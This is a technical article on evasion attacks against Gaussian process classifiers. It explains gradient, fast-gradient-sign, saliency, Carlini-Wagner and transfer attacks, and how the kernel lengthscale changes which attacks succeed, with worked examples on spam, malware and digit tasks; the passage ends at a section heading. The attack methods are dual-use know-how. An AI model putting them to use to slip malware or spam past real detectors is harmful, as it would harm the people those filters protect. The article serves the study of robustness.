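# Evasion attacks on Gaussian process classifiers, fixed-radius guarantees and the reject option

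## Gaussian process classification and test-time attacks: the background

A Gaussian process classifier labels a new input by measuring its similarity to labelled examples. An evasion attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier give the wrong class. Examples include rewording a spam message until the filter lets it through and putting stickers on a road sign to confuse a car's camera. Much of the research on such attacks concerns deep neural networks, which are hard to analyse exactly. A Gaussian process classifier is far simpler mathematically, because its prediction is a short formula in the training data. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) used that formula in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process* to argue that one kind of safety guarantee, a fixed safe distance around every training example, conflicts with learning from the examples. Their argument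 depends on specific properties of the model and a precise definition of "attack".

### A distribution over functions

In a two-class problem, the learner receives n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. Each input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The labels are +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the goal is to learn a rule that correctly labels inputs outside the training set. A Gaussian process keeps the training data to make predictions, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in its weights and no longer needs the data after training.

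The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), defines a Gaussian process in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. These variables are the values f(x) of an unknown function, one for each possible input. The lecture notes *Gaussian Processes* describe a function as roughly an infinitely long vector indexed by the inputs. The infinite length causes no trouble in practice, because a prediction at one new input involves only that input and the n training points, so a Gaussian in n + 1 dimensions is enough.

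A mean function, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), also known as the covariance function, together determine the whole process. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, on a scale where every input has similarity 1 to itself. If k(x, x′) is close to 1, then f(x) and f(x′) probably lie close together. If it is 0, knowing one value gives no information about the other. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

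k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / (2l²))

Here |x − x′| is the straight-line distance between the inputs and l is the lengthscale, the distance over which similarity fades. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of l, 0.14 at 2l and 0.01 at 3l. *The Kernel Cookbook*, a practical guide, gives the rule of thumb that a model with this kernel cannot extrapolate more than about l beyond its data.

The long version of Grosse and colleagues' paper mistakenly prints a different formula, in which l multiplies the squared distance. Under that formula, a longer lengthscale would make influence more local. With the remaining constant set to 1, two inputs at distance 1 would have a similarity of 0.78 when l is 0.5 and 0.08 when l is 5. Their text and experiments use "lengthscale" in its ordinary sense, where a short lengthscale means local influence and a steep output.

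### Predicting at a new input

Write K for the n × n table of similarities between training points, k∗ for the column of similarities between the new input x∗ and each training point, k∗∗ for the similarity of x∗ to itself, and y for the column of labels. Conditioning the Gaussian on the training data then gives

predictive mean = k∗ᵀ K⁻¹ y

predictive variance = k∗∗ − k∗ᵀ K⁻¹ k∗

If the measurements are noisy, K + σₙ²I replaces K, where σₙ² is the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix.

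The mean is a weighted sum of similarities, with one term αᵢk(xᵢ, x∗) per training point and weights α = K⁻¹y. Multiplying by K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, since two training points that almost coincide provide little more information than one. The variance starts at its prior value, which is 1 for the RBF kernel above, and falls as training points accumulate near x∗. It does not depend on the labels, so two neighbouring training points with opposite labels lower it exactly as much as two with the same label.

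In a small example, one training point with label +1 lies at position 0 on a line and another with label −1 lies at position 2, with l = 1 and no noise.

| New input | Similarity to the +1 point | Similarity to the −1 point | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.32 | +0.65 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.55 | +0.14 | 0.34 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0.011 | −0.013 | 0.9999 |

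The mean changes sign at 1, halfway between the points. At 5 the model has almost no information, so the mean is close to 0 and the variance is back near 1.

Changing the lengthscale changes these predictions considerably. With l = 0.3, the mean at 0.9 drops to 0.01 because each training point influences only its immediate surroundings. With l = 3, the mean at 5 becomes −1.8, which is larger in magnitude than the mean at the −1 training point itself. The chapter *Regression* demonstrates the same trade-off on noisy data generated with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. When the lengthscale was fixed at 0.3, the fitted noise level was 0.00005, and the model treated nearly all the variation in the data as signal. When it was fixed at 3, the fitted noise level was 0.89, and the model treated most of the signal as noise.

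Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008) show in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* that as the length scale l shrinks to zero, the similarity between any two distinct training points vanishes and the kernel matrix K becomes the identity matrix (up to a constant). The model then stops learning from the data and gives the n training labels a joint probability of 2⁻ⁿ, the same as for n fair coin tosses.

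### From regression to classes

These formulas are for regression and assume that the targets are real numbers with Gaussian noise, which class labels are not. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) keeps the Gaussian process for a hidden function f and passes its value through the link function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. A hidden value of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a hidden value of 2 becomes 0.88.

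The exact regression formulas no longer apply after this step, because the distribution of the hidden values at the training points, given the labels, is a Gaussian multiplied by n S-shaped curves, and that product is not Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. A numerical search finds this peak, f̂, which is the most probable set of hidden values. As Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, the mean hidden value at a new input is then the regression mean with f̂ in place of the labels. Averaging the link function over the remaining uncertainty in the hidden value gives the class probability.

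The Laplace approximation is among the simplest of several methods and often not the best. Nickisch and Rasmussen compared it with the alternatives and recommended expectation propagation in almost all cases, partly because Laplace centers its approximation on the distribution's peak, which can lie far from the average when the distribution is lopsided. Grosse and colleagues chose Laplace for its simplicity.

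Their formal analysis simplifies further by dropping the link function and working with the regression mean k∗ᵀK⁻¹y, treating the labels +1 and −1 as measurements. Part of the justification for this is exact. The link function is symmetric around 0, so the class probability exceeds one half exactly when the mean of the hidden function is positive. Extra variance moves the probability closer to one half but never past it, so the sign of the mean decides the class.

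Beyond this, the match is only approximate, because the classifier's mean comes from f̂ and the regression mean from y, and the two can cross zero in slightly different places. Under Laplace, every training point has a weight with the same sign as its label, but in regression it may not. For three +1 points at 0, 0.5 and 1 with l = 1, K⁻¹y gives the outer two weights of about +2.4 and the middle one a weight of about −3.2. Treating labels as real targets is nonetheless an established shortcut, and Nickisch and Rasmussen include it in their comparison as a heuristic called "label regression". A more important limitation for what follows is that the argument from signs covers which class wins but not when the classifier should refuse to classify. Grosse and colleagues justify skipping the link function by saying they are not interested in the strength of the response, yet their rule for refusing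 to classify compares that strength with a threshold.

### Kernels that fade and kernels that stop

The RBF kernel decreases towards zero with distance but never reaches it, so every training point has some influence on every possible input. At ten lengthscales the similarity is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is negligible for any practical purpose. In double precision, it rounds to zero at around 39 lengthscales.

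Other kernels have compact support, which means that the similarity is exactly zero beyond some cut-off distance. Rasmussen and Williams list a family of them built from polynomials. If r is the distance as a fraction of the cut-off, the simplest member for inputs on a line is 1 − r up to the cut-off and 0 beyond it. Kernels with compact support are usually valid only up to some maximum number of dimensions, and in this family more dimensions require a higher power. For inputs with D features, the simplest member is (1 − r) raised to the power ⌊D/2⌋ + 1 up to the cut-off. For an image of 784 pixels that power is 393, and the similarity has already fallen to 0.02 at one hundredth of the cut-off distance.

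In 2018, Grosse and colleagues assumed only that similarity approaches zero, but a later step of their proof needed similarities equal to zero. Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021) fixed this in the published version, *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, by requiring compact support. The experiments in both versions use the RBF kernel.

### What counts as evasion

Judging whether an attack has succeeded requires some standard of truth apart from the classifier. Call it the labelling oracle, o: whatever fixes the true class of any input, for example a careful human. Let f now stand for the trained classifier, and let x be an input of true class c that f classifies correctly. An evasion attack is a perturbation δ such that

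f(x + δ) = c′ ≠ c, while o(x + δ) = c

Grosse and colleagues use this definition without the condition that f classifies x correctly. The condition is worth adding because, without it, δ = 0 would count as an attack on any input that f already misclassifies, and ordinary errors would count as evasion.

The definition puts no limit on the size of δ, but the change must leave the true class the same. Even a tiny change is not evasion if it turns one class into another.

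A weaker definition, which omits the oracle and counts any change of output, is more common. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017), an earlier study of Gaussian processes and adversarial examples (the inputs that evasion attacks produce), defines an adversarial example as the result of adding to x the smallest δ for which f(x) ≠ f(x + δ). Both versions of *Killing Four Birds* also give a definition of this kind in their background sections.

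The two-point example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the true border between the classes is at 1.3 and the classifier's border is at 1. Moving an input from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the output but not the true class, so it is evasion under either definition. Moving it from 0.9 to 1.5 changes both, and the classifier is right each time. An unaltered input at 1.2 is misclassified, which is an ordinary error. Moving that input to 0.95 makes the output correct, but under the weaker definition the result is still an adversarial example. Under that definition, any classifier whose output ever changes has adversarial examples near its border, however good it is.

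Experimenters rarely have an oracle to label every altered input, so Grosse and colleagues, like most people in the field, score a classifier by whether it assigns the altered input the class of the original. This approximates the oracle reasonably well when δ is small, but less well as δ grows.

Evasion attacks happen at test time, after training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding a mislabelled example. The formal argument about fixed radii sets poisoning aside by assuming that every training label is correct. The other attacks that the paper's title calls "birds", such as membership inference (finding out whether a given example was in the training set), also happen at test time, but they extract information without changing the classifier's answers.

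### The size of a change and the knowledge of the attacker

Researchers measure δ in several ways, called norms. The L0 norm counts the features that change, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. Different norms can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. In a 784-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, switching three pixels from black to white gives an L0 norm of 3, an L2 norm of 1.7 and an L∞ norm of 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives norms of 784, 2.8 and 0.1, respectively. An RBF kernel depends only on L2 distance, so its value between the original and altered images falls more for the faint overall shift than for the three switched pixels.

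The appropriate norm depends on the threat. Grosse and colleagues consider L0 well suited to binary data such as malware features, and L2 and L∞ well suited to images. Smith and colleagues prefer L0 even for images, because a real attacker can often change only a small part of the input, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the trained model, a gray-box attacker knows the algorithm but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker does not know which algorithm is in use. Someone without access to the model can still mount a transfer attack by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and trying it on the real one. The two versions of *Killing Four Birds* list the same classifiers with the same accuracies but differ on what the evasion attacker knows about the data. In the 2018 version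 the attacker has full knowledge of the data, while the attacker that Grosse and colleagues describe in 2021 knows the features but not the training data. This difference does not affect the formal argument, which does not depend on what the attacker knows.

So far the classifier has had to assign a class to every input. At position 5 in the two-point example, it would assign −1 even though the mean is only −0.013. A reject option, or abstention, allows it to assign no class. A simple rule is to assign a class only when the absolute value of the mean exceeds a threshold, or only when the input is similar enough to a training point. An attacker who causes a rejection has not achieved evasion as defined above, because a rejection is not a wrong class.

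### Why study Gaussian processes

Anyone who has the kernel, its parameters and the training data can write out the regression mean at any input and see what each training point contributes to it. Training is also deterministic, so the same data and parameters always produce the same classifier, whereas a neural network's weights depend on a random starting point.

The third attraction is that the user can set the lengthscale, l, directly. Normally an optimiser chooses it by maximising the probability that the model gives to the training labels, but Grosse and colleagues fixed it by hand before training. On a banknote-forgery task, they trained one classifier with l = 0.3 and another with l = 2, and both reached 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs. Any difference between the two under attack must therefore come from the shape of the function. With neural networks, researchers can usually influence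 that shape only indirectly, through regularisation or some defence added to training.

Gaussian processes scale poorly because the computation needed to solve for K⁻¹y grows with the cube of the number of training points. The classifiers in *Killing Four Birds* each learned from 500 to 1,500 examples. People use Gaussian processes in practice, including in medicine, so the results have some direct application. Extending the results to large neural networks requires an argument beyond the algebra of Gaussian processes.

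## How an attack moves an input across the decision boundary

The predictive mean is a smooth function of the input, so an attacker who has the kernel and the training data can differentiate it to find the small change that lowers it fastest. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used this idea against kernel classifiers. Earlier evasion methods worked only on linear classifiers and on classifiers that confine one of the two classes to a convex region. One of the new targets was the support vector machine (SVM), which scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to training points, plus a constant. The mean of a Gaussian process has nearly the same form, so the method applies to it almost unchanged.

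### The gradient of the mean

The mean at x is Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the weights α = K⁻¹y stay fixed when x moves. Only the similarities change. For the RBF kernel, the derivative of k(x, xᵢ) with respect to x is −k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)/l², which gives

∇mean(x) = −Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ) / l²

Each training point contributes one vector to this sum. The factor −(x − xᵢ) points from the input towards the training point, and the sign of αᵢ determines whether moving that way raises or lowers the mean. To change the predicted label from +1 to −1, the attacker lowers the mean by moving the input away from training points with positive weight, which are usually the +1 examples, and towards those with negative weight.

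The size of a training point's contribution to the gradient of the latent mean depends on its distance from the input. The contribution is zero when the two coincide and largest at a distance of one length-scale l, where its size is 0.61|αᵢ|/l. It falls to 0.27|αᵢ|/l at 2l and 0.03|αᵢ|/l at 3l.

In the earlier example, the +1 point is at 0, the −1 point is at 2 and l = 1. The similarity between the two points is 0.135, so the weights are ±1/(1 − 0.135), or about ±1.157. At x = 0.8 the mean is 1.157 × (0.726 − 0.487) = 0.277. The +1 point contributes −0.67 to the gradient and the −1 point contributes −0.68, so the slope is −1.35. Dividing 0.277 by 1.35 gives an estimated distance to the boundary of about 0.205. The boundary is actually at x = 1, exactly 0.2 away. A slightly larger shift in that direction flips the class, since the mean at x = 1.01 is −0.014.

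Under the Laplace approximation the formula is the same, with f̂ in place of y. The sign of the mean decides the class, so an attacker has to consider the variance only when the wrong answer must also be confident. The attacks in *How Wrong Am I?* seek only a different class and ignore the variance.

### Where the gradient misleads

If the input starts at −0.5 instead of 0.8, the classifier again correctly labels it +1, but the slope there is +0.38, so the mean falls as the input moves left, away from the −1 point. An attacker following the gradient therefore moves into a region with no training points. At −3 the mean is 0.013 and the slope is 0.04, and at −5 the slope is 0.00002. The mean never becomes negative on this side, so the attack fails from any starting point left of about −0.2, where the mean peaks.

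Biggio and colleagues warned that gradient descent could end in such a flat region. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) demonstrates this with two SVMs trained on the same two-feature data. Their RBF kernels correspond to lengthscales of about 0.07 and 0.007, and both classified the test data perfectly. From the same two starting points, gradient descent reached the boundary of the first model, but on the second the points either moved away from the boundary or needed far more steps.

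Attacks on Gaussian process classifiers can fail. *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, a tutorial notebook for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, attacks a classifier with a kernel lengthscale of 0.4, trained on 100 points in two interlocking crescents. Some of the altered inputs drift away from all the data. Many attempts with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps within a fixed distance of the original input, also fail.

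As a remedy, Biggio and colleagues added a "mimicry" term to the objective, which rewards the attacker for moving to places where examples of the other class are dense. They tested it on malicious PDF files, described by how often certain keywords occur. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Without the mimicry term, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade a linear SVM, while SVMs with an RBF kernel were harder to evade. The term made one of the RBF models considerably easier to evade, but it slowed the attack on the linear SVM, which already worked without it.

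An attacker who has the training data can also find the boundary without using the gradient. In noise-free regression, the mean is continuous and equals the label at every training point. It must therefore cross zero on the straight line from any input with a positive mean to any −1 training point. For an input at −0.5, the crossing is at 1, a shift of 1.5. A shift that large may well change the true class, but the crossing shows that a flat gradient makes the boundary harder to find without removing it.

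### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method for neural networks. It changes every feature by the same amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of the derivative. For a Gaussian process classifier and an input of class y (+1 or −1), the step is

x′ = x − ε · y · sign(∇mean(x))

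If the mean were linear, this would be the most damaging change under an L∞ limit of ε. It would move the mean by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which tends to grow with the number of features. With 784 pixels and a derivative of 0.01 for each, changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the mean by 0.78. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. On a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, for which the linear calculation is exact, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

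The mean of a Gaussian process is curved, so a step based on the gradient may not change the mean as predicted. In the two-point example, a step of 0.1 from 0.8 leaves the mean at 0.14, and a step of 0.25 takes it to −0.07. In an image of 784 pixels, a step of 0.1 per pixel covers a straight-line distance of 2.8. If l = 1, that is nearly three lengthscales, and the gradient at the start is a poor guide to the mean at the end.

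Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, observed this weakness of the attack when they tested it on a hybrid model, a neural network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. On handwritten digits, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly with ε than an ordinary network's. They suggested that the single step moved inputs out of the original class's region but not towards another class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack was more effective, perhaps because the classes there do not form neat clusters.

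*How Wrong Am I?* applied the one-step attack directly to Gaussian process classifiers. The table gives the percentage of altered inputs that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Task | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 50.4 |
| Digits, 1 or 9 | 99.8 | 90.6 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| PDF malware | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| Spam | 60.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

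These figures probably understate the strength of the attack. An attack that works on both classes should push accuracy towards zero, and ordinary neural networks in the same study did drop to between 0.1% and 6.3% at ε = 0.4. The Gaussian process classifier instead levelled off at 51.0% on the 1-or-9 task. Two SVMs and two neural networks also scored exactly 51.0% on the same altered digits at ε = 0.2. This would be expected if the attack pushed every digit towards the same class, as the printed algorithm does. It adds ε · sign(∇mean) whatever the class of the input, which raises the mean and moves +1 inputs further from the decision boundary. The formula above includes the factor y to correct this. It is unknown whether the code had the same error, but the matching accuracies are evidence that it did.

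### A few features: the saliency method

A malware author may be able to change only a few features but change each one completely. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed the Jacobian-based saliency method for this kind of attack. It takes the derivative of every class output with respect to every feature and selects features that raise the target class's output while lowering the others. On a digit-recognition network, it produced the chosen wrong class 97% of the time and changed an average of 4% of the pixels (about 32 of 784).

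A two-class Gaussian process classifier has only one hidden function, so whatever favours one class counts equally against the other. The ranking then depends only on the absolute size of each entry in the gradient. With the sign corrected as before, the version in *How Wrong Am I?* works like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the mean at the current input.
2. Set the entries for features that have already changed to zero.
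3. Find the feature with the largest remaining entry and move it to its extreme value, in the direction that favours the other class.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed, give up if too many features have changed, and otherwise return to the first step.

The successful attacks changed few features, an average of 1.5 on the 1-or-9 task, 2.8 on the 3-or-8 task, 2.0 of the 1,223 malware features and 6.9 of the 57 spam features.

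With binary features, a few changes can be enough because each one rescales the input's similarity to every training point. Switching a feature from 0 to 1 changes the squared distance to each point by exactly 1. This multiplies the similarity by exp(1/(2l²)) for training points that have the feature and by exp(−1/(2l²)) for those that lack it. With l = 1, these factors are 1.65 and 0.61. If a feature is common in one class and rare in the other, switching it on shifts the whole sum toward the first class, and the attacker can calculate the effect exactly without a derivative.

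### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem, with the size of the change as part of what the attacker minimises. Their L2 attack, written for a +1 input to a two-class Gaussian process classifier, becomes

minimise |δ|² + c · max(mean(x + δ), −κ)

The first term keeps the change small and the second lowers the mean. The original uses the gap between the scores of two classes instead of the mean.

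The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the two-point example, starting at 0.8 with κ = 0, c = 0.1 moves the input only to about 0.87, where the label is still +1. Once c exceeds about 0.285, the solution reaches the boundary at 1. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest c that worked, running up to 10,000 optimiser steps for each candidate.

The parameter κ sets how far past the boundary the attack is meant to push the input. With κ = 0, pushing further has no benefit once the mean reaches zero. With κ = 0.5 and a large enough c, the attack continues until the mean is −0.5, which happens when the input is about 1.37, so the shift is 0.57 instead of 0.2.

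Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attack writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and searches over w. To avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum, it can start from several random points near the original image.

Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks to test defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded every time, which shows that a low success rate can result from a poor search as well as from a robust model.

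The same doubt applies to the hybrid model of Bradshaw and colleagues. The Carlini and Wagner attack failed on 381 of 1,000 digits with this model, but on none with the ordinary networks. When it succeeded, it needed a larger change on average than on an ordinary network. But Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings and warned that tuning might make it more effective. The model may have been harder to fool, or the search may have run into the flat regions described above.

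Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested a plain Gaussian process classifier more directly in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. They used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser, to look for the smallest L2 change that gave the wrong class a confidence above 0.95. One version of the attack also kept the model's uncertainty low. On spam, digits and pictures of clothing, every attack produced the wrong class, though the confidence was often just below the target, at around 0.948. Flat regions therefore did not protect the classifier, at least on these tasks.

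### Attacking through a substitute

A transfer attack needs a substitute model, and a small amount of data can be enough to train one. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collected 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the real classifier, and labelled them by querying it. The attack was only slightly less likely to evade the classifier than one made with full knowledge of the model.

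An attack built on a substitute works against the real classifier when their boundaries are close together, or when the change is large enough to cover the gap. Suppose the real classifier has training points at 0 and 2, as before, but the substitute has its +1 point at −0.1 and its −1 point at 1.9, which puts its boundary at 0.9. The smallest successful attack on the substitute from 0.8 stops just past 0.9 and fails against the real classifier, whose boundary is at 1. Raising κ enough moves the input past 1 as well. This may be why small optimised changes often transfer badly. In tests by Bradshaw and colleagues, the hybrid model misclassified only 0.9% of the digits that had fooled their ordinary network.

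The choice of substitute can greatly change how well an attack works. On the 1-or-9 task in *How Wrong Am I?*, L2 attacks computed on an ordinary neural network left the Gaussian process classifier with 99.8% accuracy, but attacks computed on a network trained to imitate the internal representation of a related Gaussian process model reduced it to 56.6%. On the 3-or-8 task, both substitutes reduced accuracy to about 54%. On the spam data, a one-step attack with ε = 0.1 left the classifier with 35% accuracy when computed on a Gaussian process classifier but only 7% when computed on an ordinary network, which again suggests that something was wrong with the direct attack.

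A Gaussian process classifier can serve as the substitute. Grosse and colleagues wanted to attack Bayesian neural networks, which put probability distributions on their weights, but their uncertainty estimates are too jagged for an optimiser to follow easily. Grosse and colleagues computed the attacks on the smoother Gaussian process instead, and the Bayesian networks misclassified many of the resulting inputs.

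### Is the flip an evasion?

All these methods find inputs at which the classifier's output changes. Evasion also requires the true class to stay the same, and the gradient contains no information about that.

In the two-point example, whether a flip counts as an evasion depends on where the labelling oracle puts the true border. If the border is at 1.3, as supposed earlier, the flip just past 1 is an evasion, but the more confident attack with κ = 0.5 is not, because it ends at 1.37, past the true border. If the true border is at 1, the classifier is right on both sides and no evasion is possible. If it is at 0.9, moving the input to 0.95 changes the true class but not the output, which is an error but not an evasion. The training labels at 0 and 2 are compatible with all three borders. The classifier's own boundary is at 1 because the two points are symmetrical.

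With more features, a flip can be an evasion even if the classifier has the right border along the feature that determines the true class. Suppose the true class depends only on the first feature, with the border at 1, and the training points are (0, 0) with label +1 and (2, 2) with label −1. The RBF kernel gives both features equal weight, so the classifier's boundary is the line where they add up to 2. The classifier correctly labels the input (0.8, 0.8) as +1. Raising only the second feature to 1.25 brings the sum to 2.05 and flips the output to −1, but the oracle's label is still +1 because it doesn't depend on that feature.

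## How the lengthscale changes which attacks succeed

A Gaussian process classifier with a long lengthscale has a flatter output, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the output by the same amount. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected classifiers with long lengthscales to misclassify fewer attacked inputs. Their experiments confirmed this for carefully optimised attacks, but short lengthscales did better against large one-step attacks.

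### A flatter output with the same boundary

The two-point example (+1 at 0 and −1 at 2) shows a gap in the prediction, because the mean crosses zero at 1 for every lengthscale. Slopes in the table are absolute values.

| Lengthscale | Mean at 1.2 | Slope at the boundary | Steepest slope anywhere | Input where the mean reaches −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.028 | 0.09 | 2.02 | 1.65 |
| 1 | −0.277 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
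| 3 | −0.211 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.48 |

The steepest slope does fall as the lengthscale grows, which is the assumption behind the prediction. But with l = 0.3 the steep parts lie close to the training points, and the output is almost flat at the boundary. An attacker who starts at 0.8 and only needs to change the predicted class needs a shift of just over 0.2 at all three lengthscales. The lengthscale matters here only to an attacker who wants a confident error. Reaching a mean of −0.5 takes a shift of 0.85 with l = 0.3, 0.57 with l = 1 and 0.68 with l = 3, so even then a longer lengthscale is not consistently safer.

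Noise has a similar effect. Adding a noise variance of 1 with l = 1 shrinks the two weights from ±1.157 to ±0.536. This makes the output less than half as steep everywhere, but the boundary stays at 1. The distance an attacker must cover depends on the size of the mean relative to its slope, and flattening the output can shrink both together.

### Eight tasks, two lengthscales each

With more training points, the lengthscale moves the boundary, so finding out which setting is safer takes an experiment. Grosse and colleagues trained two classifiers for each task, with lengthscales that gave similar accuracy on unaltered inputs. They chose these lengthscales after testing values from 0 to 151.

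| Task | Training points | Short l | Accuracy (%) | Long l | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files (Hidost) | 500 | 0.5 | 98.4 | 1.9 | 99.6 |
| Android malware (Drebin) | 750 | 0.5 | 94.0 | 1.9 | 94.8 |
| Spam | 500 | 0.3 | 91.7 | 5 | 90.2 |
| Forged banknotes | 500 | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 9 or 1 | 500 | 1 | 98.3 | 8 | 99.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 3 or 8 | 500 | 1 | 93.4 | 8 | 97.1 |
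| Photographed digits (SVHN), 9 or 1 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.5 | 16 | 87.6 |
| Photographed digits (SVHN), 1 or 0 | 1,500 | 8 | 88.7 | 16 | 88.7 |

The attacks were computed on neural networks, a linear SVM and a substitute Gaussian process classifier, rather than directly on the two classifiers being tested. Each of the two was then tested for how often it still gave the altered inputs their original class. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method with steps from 0.001 to 0.4, the saliency method, and Carlini and Wagner's optimised attacks for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. The chart of the results covers seven of the tasks, only one of which is for malware.

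Classifiers with a short lengthscale generally recovered the original class more often, especially for fast gradient steps larger than 0.01. Those with a long lengthscale did better against optimised attacks such as the L2 attack.

The chart cannot confirm the direction of these differences, because Grosse and colleagues define a positive value in the published version as an advantage for the short lengthscale in the text but for the long one in the caption. The introduction, the written results and the conclusion all give the direction stated above, as does the 2018 version. In Grosse and colleagues' conference slides, the slide on evasion agrees with the paper, but the closing slide lists short lengthscales as harder to attack with optimised attacks. This is probably a slip, since everything else indicates the opposite.

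Grosse and colleagues also found that short lengthscales gave "only a slight advantage" when the classifier had to answer every time. Some of the paired classifiers differed in accuracy even before any attack. On the 3-or-8 task, the long-lengthscale classifier started out 3.7 points more accurate, so a lead of that size under attack would mean little. The study tested only two lengthscales per task, so we can't tell whether a value in between would do better or worse than both.

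### Near neighbours and distant crowds

In the 2018 version, Grosse and colleagues illustrate why the best lengthscale depends on the attack, using two interlocking crescents of points and two lengthscales, one 12 times the other. The long-lengthscale classifier is confident even in areas far from all the training data, so a single large step that overshoots the other class can still land on the wrong side of the boundary. The short-lengthscale classifier's boundary bends around individual training points, and an attack that takes many small steps can exploit one of the bends.

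A small calculation shows both effects, assuming that all training points have weights of the same size. A large step has moved a +1 input into a sparse region, where one +1 training point is at distance 1 and five −1 training points are at distance 2. With l = 0.5, the +1 point contributes 0.135 and the five −1 points contribute 0.002 in total, so the classifier is still correct. With l = 3, the contributions are 0.95 and 4.0, so the attack succeeds.

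The long lengthscale does better if the labels of the training points are swapped. In this case, a small, well-aimed change has moved a +1 input to distance 1 from a single −1 point, with five +1 points at distance 2. The five +1 points outweigh the one −1 point when l = 3, but not when l = 0.5. A short lengthscale makes the classifier behave much like a nearest-neighbour rule, which protects inputs that are still closest to their own class but leaves inputs vulnerable when a stray point of the other class is closer.

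The step sizes on the image tasks fit this account. A step of 0.1 per pixel moves a 784-pixel image a distance of 2.8, and a step of 0.4 moves it 11.2. With l = 8, the similarity between the original and altered images is 0.94 for the smaller step and 0.38 for the larger one. With l = 1, it is 0.02 for the smaller step and about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ for the larger. A classifier with l = 1 that still predicts the right digit after the larger step may therefore be basing that prediction on a mean so close to zero that it provides almost no evidence.

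When the computed mean is exactly zero, a classifier that must answer falls back on a default class. Grosse and colleagues found in 2018 that many of the long lengthscale's advantages disappeared when they counted these outputs as refusals, because some of the correct answers had come from a default class that happened to be right. Part of the measured difference between the lengthscales therefore came from how the software breaks ties.

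### What a transferred attack measures

Grosse and colleagues used transferred attacks so that the altered inputs would not depend on the curvature of either classifier. The comparison is fair in that both classifiers face the same inputs, but it measures whether each classifier makes the same mistakes as the substitute rather than how close an input is to the classifier's own boundary.

The problem is worst for the optimised attacks, which stop just past the substitute's boundary. A long-lengthscale classifier may resist them only because its boundary is slightly further out in that direction, and an attacker who targeted the classifier itself might find a much closer part of the boundary. The choice of substitute alone can decide the result, as it did in *How Wrong Am I?*

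A transferred attack can make a classifier look much more robust than it is, as a recent test on another kernel classifier shows. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (Islam and Shihavuddin, 2026) tested SVMs that detect cyberattacks on electricity grids, including one that used a similarity computed by a simulated quantum circuit. That SVM was scored by macro-F1, an average over the classes that combines missed cases and false alarms, with chance at 0.50. It scored 0.56 on unaltered data, 0.52 under an attack transferred from a neural network, and 0.01 under an attack computed on the SVM itself.

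The transferred attack could do little damage because the detector started barely above chance. But the direct attack reduced the score to 0.01, which means it reversed nearly every answer, and no one could have predicted this from the transfer result. Islam and Shihavuddin also found that, with a poorly fitted substitute, attacks transferred over four times more strongly in one direction between two models than in the other. The difference disappeared when they fitted the substitute properly.

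### Short lengthscales and failing gradients

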